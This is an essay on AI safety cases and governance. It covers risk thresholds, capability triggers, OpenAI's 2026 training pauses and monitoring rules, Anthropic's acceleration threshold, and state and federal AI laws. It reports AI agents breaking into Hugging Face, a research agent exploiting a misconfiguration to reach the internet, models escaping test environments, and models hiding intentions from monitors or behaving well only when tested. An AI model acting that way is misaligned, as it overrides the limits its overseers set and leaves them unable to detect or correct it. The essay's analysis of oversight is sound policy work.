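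A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries and criticizes how AI researchers have adapted it. A good case states what could go wrong, explains what would prevent it, and gives evidence that the prevention works. The evidence can include test counts, but the reader can see which assumptions they depend on.

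A developer might argue that a very capable AI is still too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. The first argument is the easiest to make, but it stops working as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra at the most dangerous level for hacking, so it can't argue that the model is too weak to do harm that way. It has to rely on safeguards and on the model's values.

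A safety case can fail when the people preparing it already assume the system is safe. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, after contractors and officials had completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

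In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

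According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, OpenAI's guidelines require someone from another team to write a dissent report looking for holes in the safety argument for a training run, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If new evidence, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

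A dissent report is a good remedy for the Nimrod problem, provided that its writer has enough time and will keep their job even if they lose the argument. The veto also strengthens OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can approve or reject. But everyone with a veto still works for the company that wants to train the model.

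A safety case can also depend on different safeguards at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company says current research does not let it rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training, so it confines and monitors its models. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, and OpenAI depends more on alignment.

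When the same model leaves confinement, safety depends more on its values. A safety review between the stages justifies the change by testing how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI also continues to monitor frontier models in employee use, which helps. Still, if a model can behave well during a test and badly afterwards, this review is the weakest point in the argument, and an outside critic should examine it first.

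### Limits on risk and triggers for action

Somebody has to define "acceptably safe", and one way is to set a maximum probability of disaster in advance. In 1942, physicists working toward the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who led part of the project, had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been greater than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower.

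The story is a rare case of someone naming a limit for the risk of human extinction, but it also shows the problems with such limits. Hans Bethe, who checked the physics, thought that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, and it is unclear where three in a million came from. It is also hard to justify a claim to have met a limit that low, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument can easily add more risk than the limit allows. And the people building the bomb also judged whether it met the limit.

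Anyone who sets a risk limit has to say whether it applies to each system or to all of them together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 50 frontier systems a year, and regulators allow each an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The total risk over ten years is about 39%. With Compton's limit for each system, it would be about 0.15%. A regulator who starts from the total risk society will accept has to divide it among the developers, and each new competitor makes everyone's share smaller.

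Because nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly, most companies use capabilities as triggers. Under its framework, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features these policies share, including conditions for halting deployment, separate conditions for halting development, and testing that brings out a model's full ability.

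A trigger has to come well before the danger. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a score of 100 and rises by 10 points a month. The developer tests every three months, needs two months to build safeguards, and knows that the tests may underestimate the model by 15 points. The trigger should then be no higher than

100 − 30 − 20 − 15 = 35.

If progress doubles to 20 points a month, the same calculation gives a trigger of −15, so no trigger leaves enough time. The developer then has to build the safeguards beforehand or test more often. Monthly tests would bring the trigger back up to 25. A threshold that left enough time when the developer wrote its policy can therefore become dangerously high if progress speeds up.

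### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it concluded on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs.

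OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping. When monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

The rule was soon tested on 20 September, when a research agent working on a search task used a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped after two and a half hours. If this was an alert of the highest priority, the teams missed the August deadline by well over an hour.

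OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added two independent layers of blocks. It has since built a system called the Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the instruction, but in September people were slow to give it. A more useful change is that work now pauses automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

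OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour.

These decisions show that a leading company can stop valuable work without being legally required to. They are weaker evidence that its rules would stop it before something goes wrong, because both training pauses followed breaches. The conditions for restarting were also vague. During the September pause, OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That lets the company restart whenever it feels ready and gives outsiders no way to check its decision.

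Monitoring can also fail, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives, as Fortune (2026) notes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to minimize the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning. If models learn to do so anyway, there may be no alert to trigger the 30-minute rule.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

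Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. With access to internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

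On 10 November, five days after METR's estimate, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones.

Acting on a forecast is sensible, since a company that waits for the full effect has less time to prepare. But METR's criticism was about the present. If an outside evaluator finds that a risk report understated the current pace of change, readers should trust the company's other reassuring estimates less, at least until someone checks them.

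The public can't easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and publishing a way to speed up progress would make the race worse. A regulator with confidential access could examine the evidence without spreading it. At present, METR can examine it only because Anthropic gives it access.

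### What the laws add

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic AI risk in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, exactly a year later. According to TensorFeed, SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers (2026) describes New York's law in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes Illinois's in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

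| Law | In force | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |

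These laws mostly require developers to describe what they do and report when something goes wrong. That is useful because a company that has published a limit will find it harder to deny having set one. The Illinois audits go further because someone outside the company will check its conduct. But a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it faithfully could still meet much of what the laws require.

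Rules about releases can also miss harm from models that haven't been released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's law and the European Union's AI Act, applies its risk assessments to models released outside the company. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models evading oversight. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage in July.

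Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

- Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
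- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

If the government has the power to block dangerous models, it can still be left having to prove that they are dangerous. Schiff's approval requirement would come closer to making developers prove that their models are safe, but they would need approval only before release, which is too late to prevent harm during training. Evaluators inside the companies could catch problems earlier. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time if Irving is right that superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years.

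The federal government has already intervened without such a law. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model, and asked Anthropic to restrict two of its own models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in August but did not release it. Officials may have good reasons to keep test questions secret, but if they also keep the standard secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they apply it equally to every company.

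The companies say they want firmer rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national requirements that depend on capability, and promises support for state laws until Congress acts. This fits the company's interests as well as the public's, because under a rule that applies to every company, none has to fall behind its competitors by stopping alone.

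### How to tell that a standard is failing

One sign that a limit has failed is that developers move it when a system reaches it. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective. Even so, the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standard. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as a model seemed to be reaching the top level.

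A developer can rewrite its safety framework without weakening it. Most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, and the company added controls in August. The way to tell whether a rewrite weakened the framework is to check whether the company then did something the old version would have forbidden. A developer that publishes both versions and the result of that check deserves more trust than one that only announces an improved policy.

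A company shouldn't be the only judge of whether it needs to pause, because it has the most to lose from pausing. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Yet Claude models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems during evaluations. An outside reviewer might still have agreed with Anthropic. Courts can provide an outside check, but they usually act late. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and that the state wants a court to order safeguards.

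A trigger can also be useless because nobody has decided what should happen when it is reached. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described a plan to require every laboratory to show adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. Shared thresholds would help with competition, but the proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies and what a developer must do to pass.

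A complete commitment would fill those gaps, as in this invented example. If a model succeeds at more than 20% of a hidden set of break-in tasks, the head of security stops the run that day. The run restarts only after an outside team, using the strongest models available, has failed to escape the new confinement in 1,000 independent attempts. By the 3/*n* rule, that would put the escape rate for such attempts below about 0.3%. People could still argue that 0.3% is far too high or that the outside team was too weak, but they would know what the company had promised and could check whether it did so.
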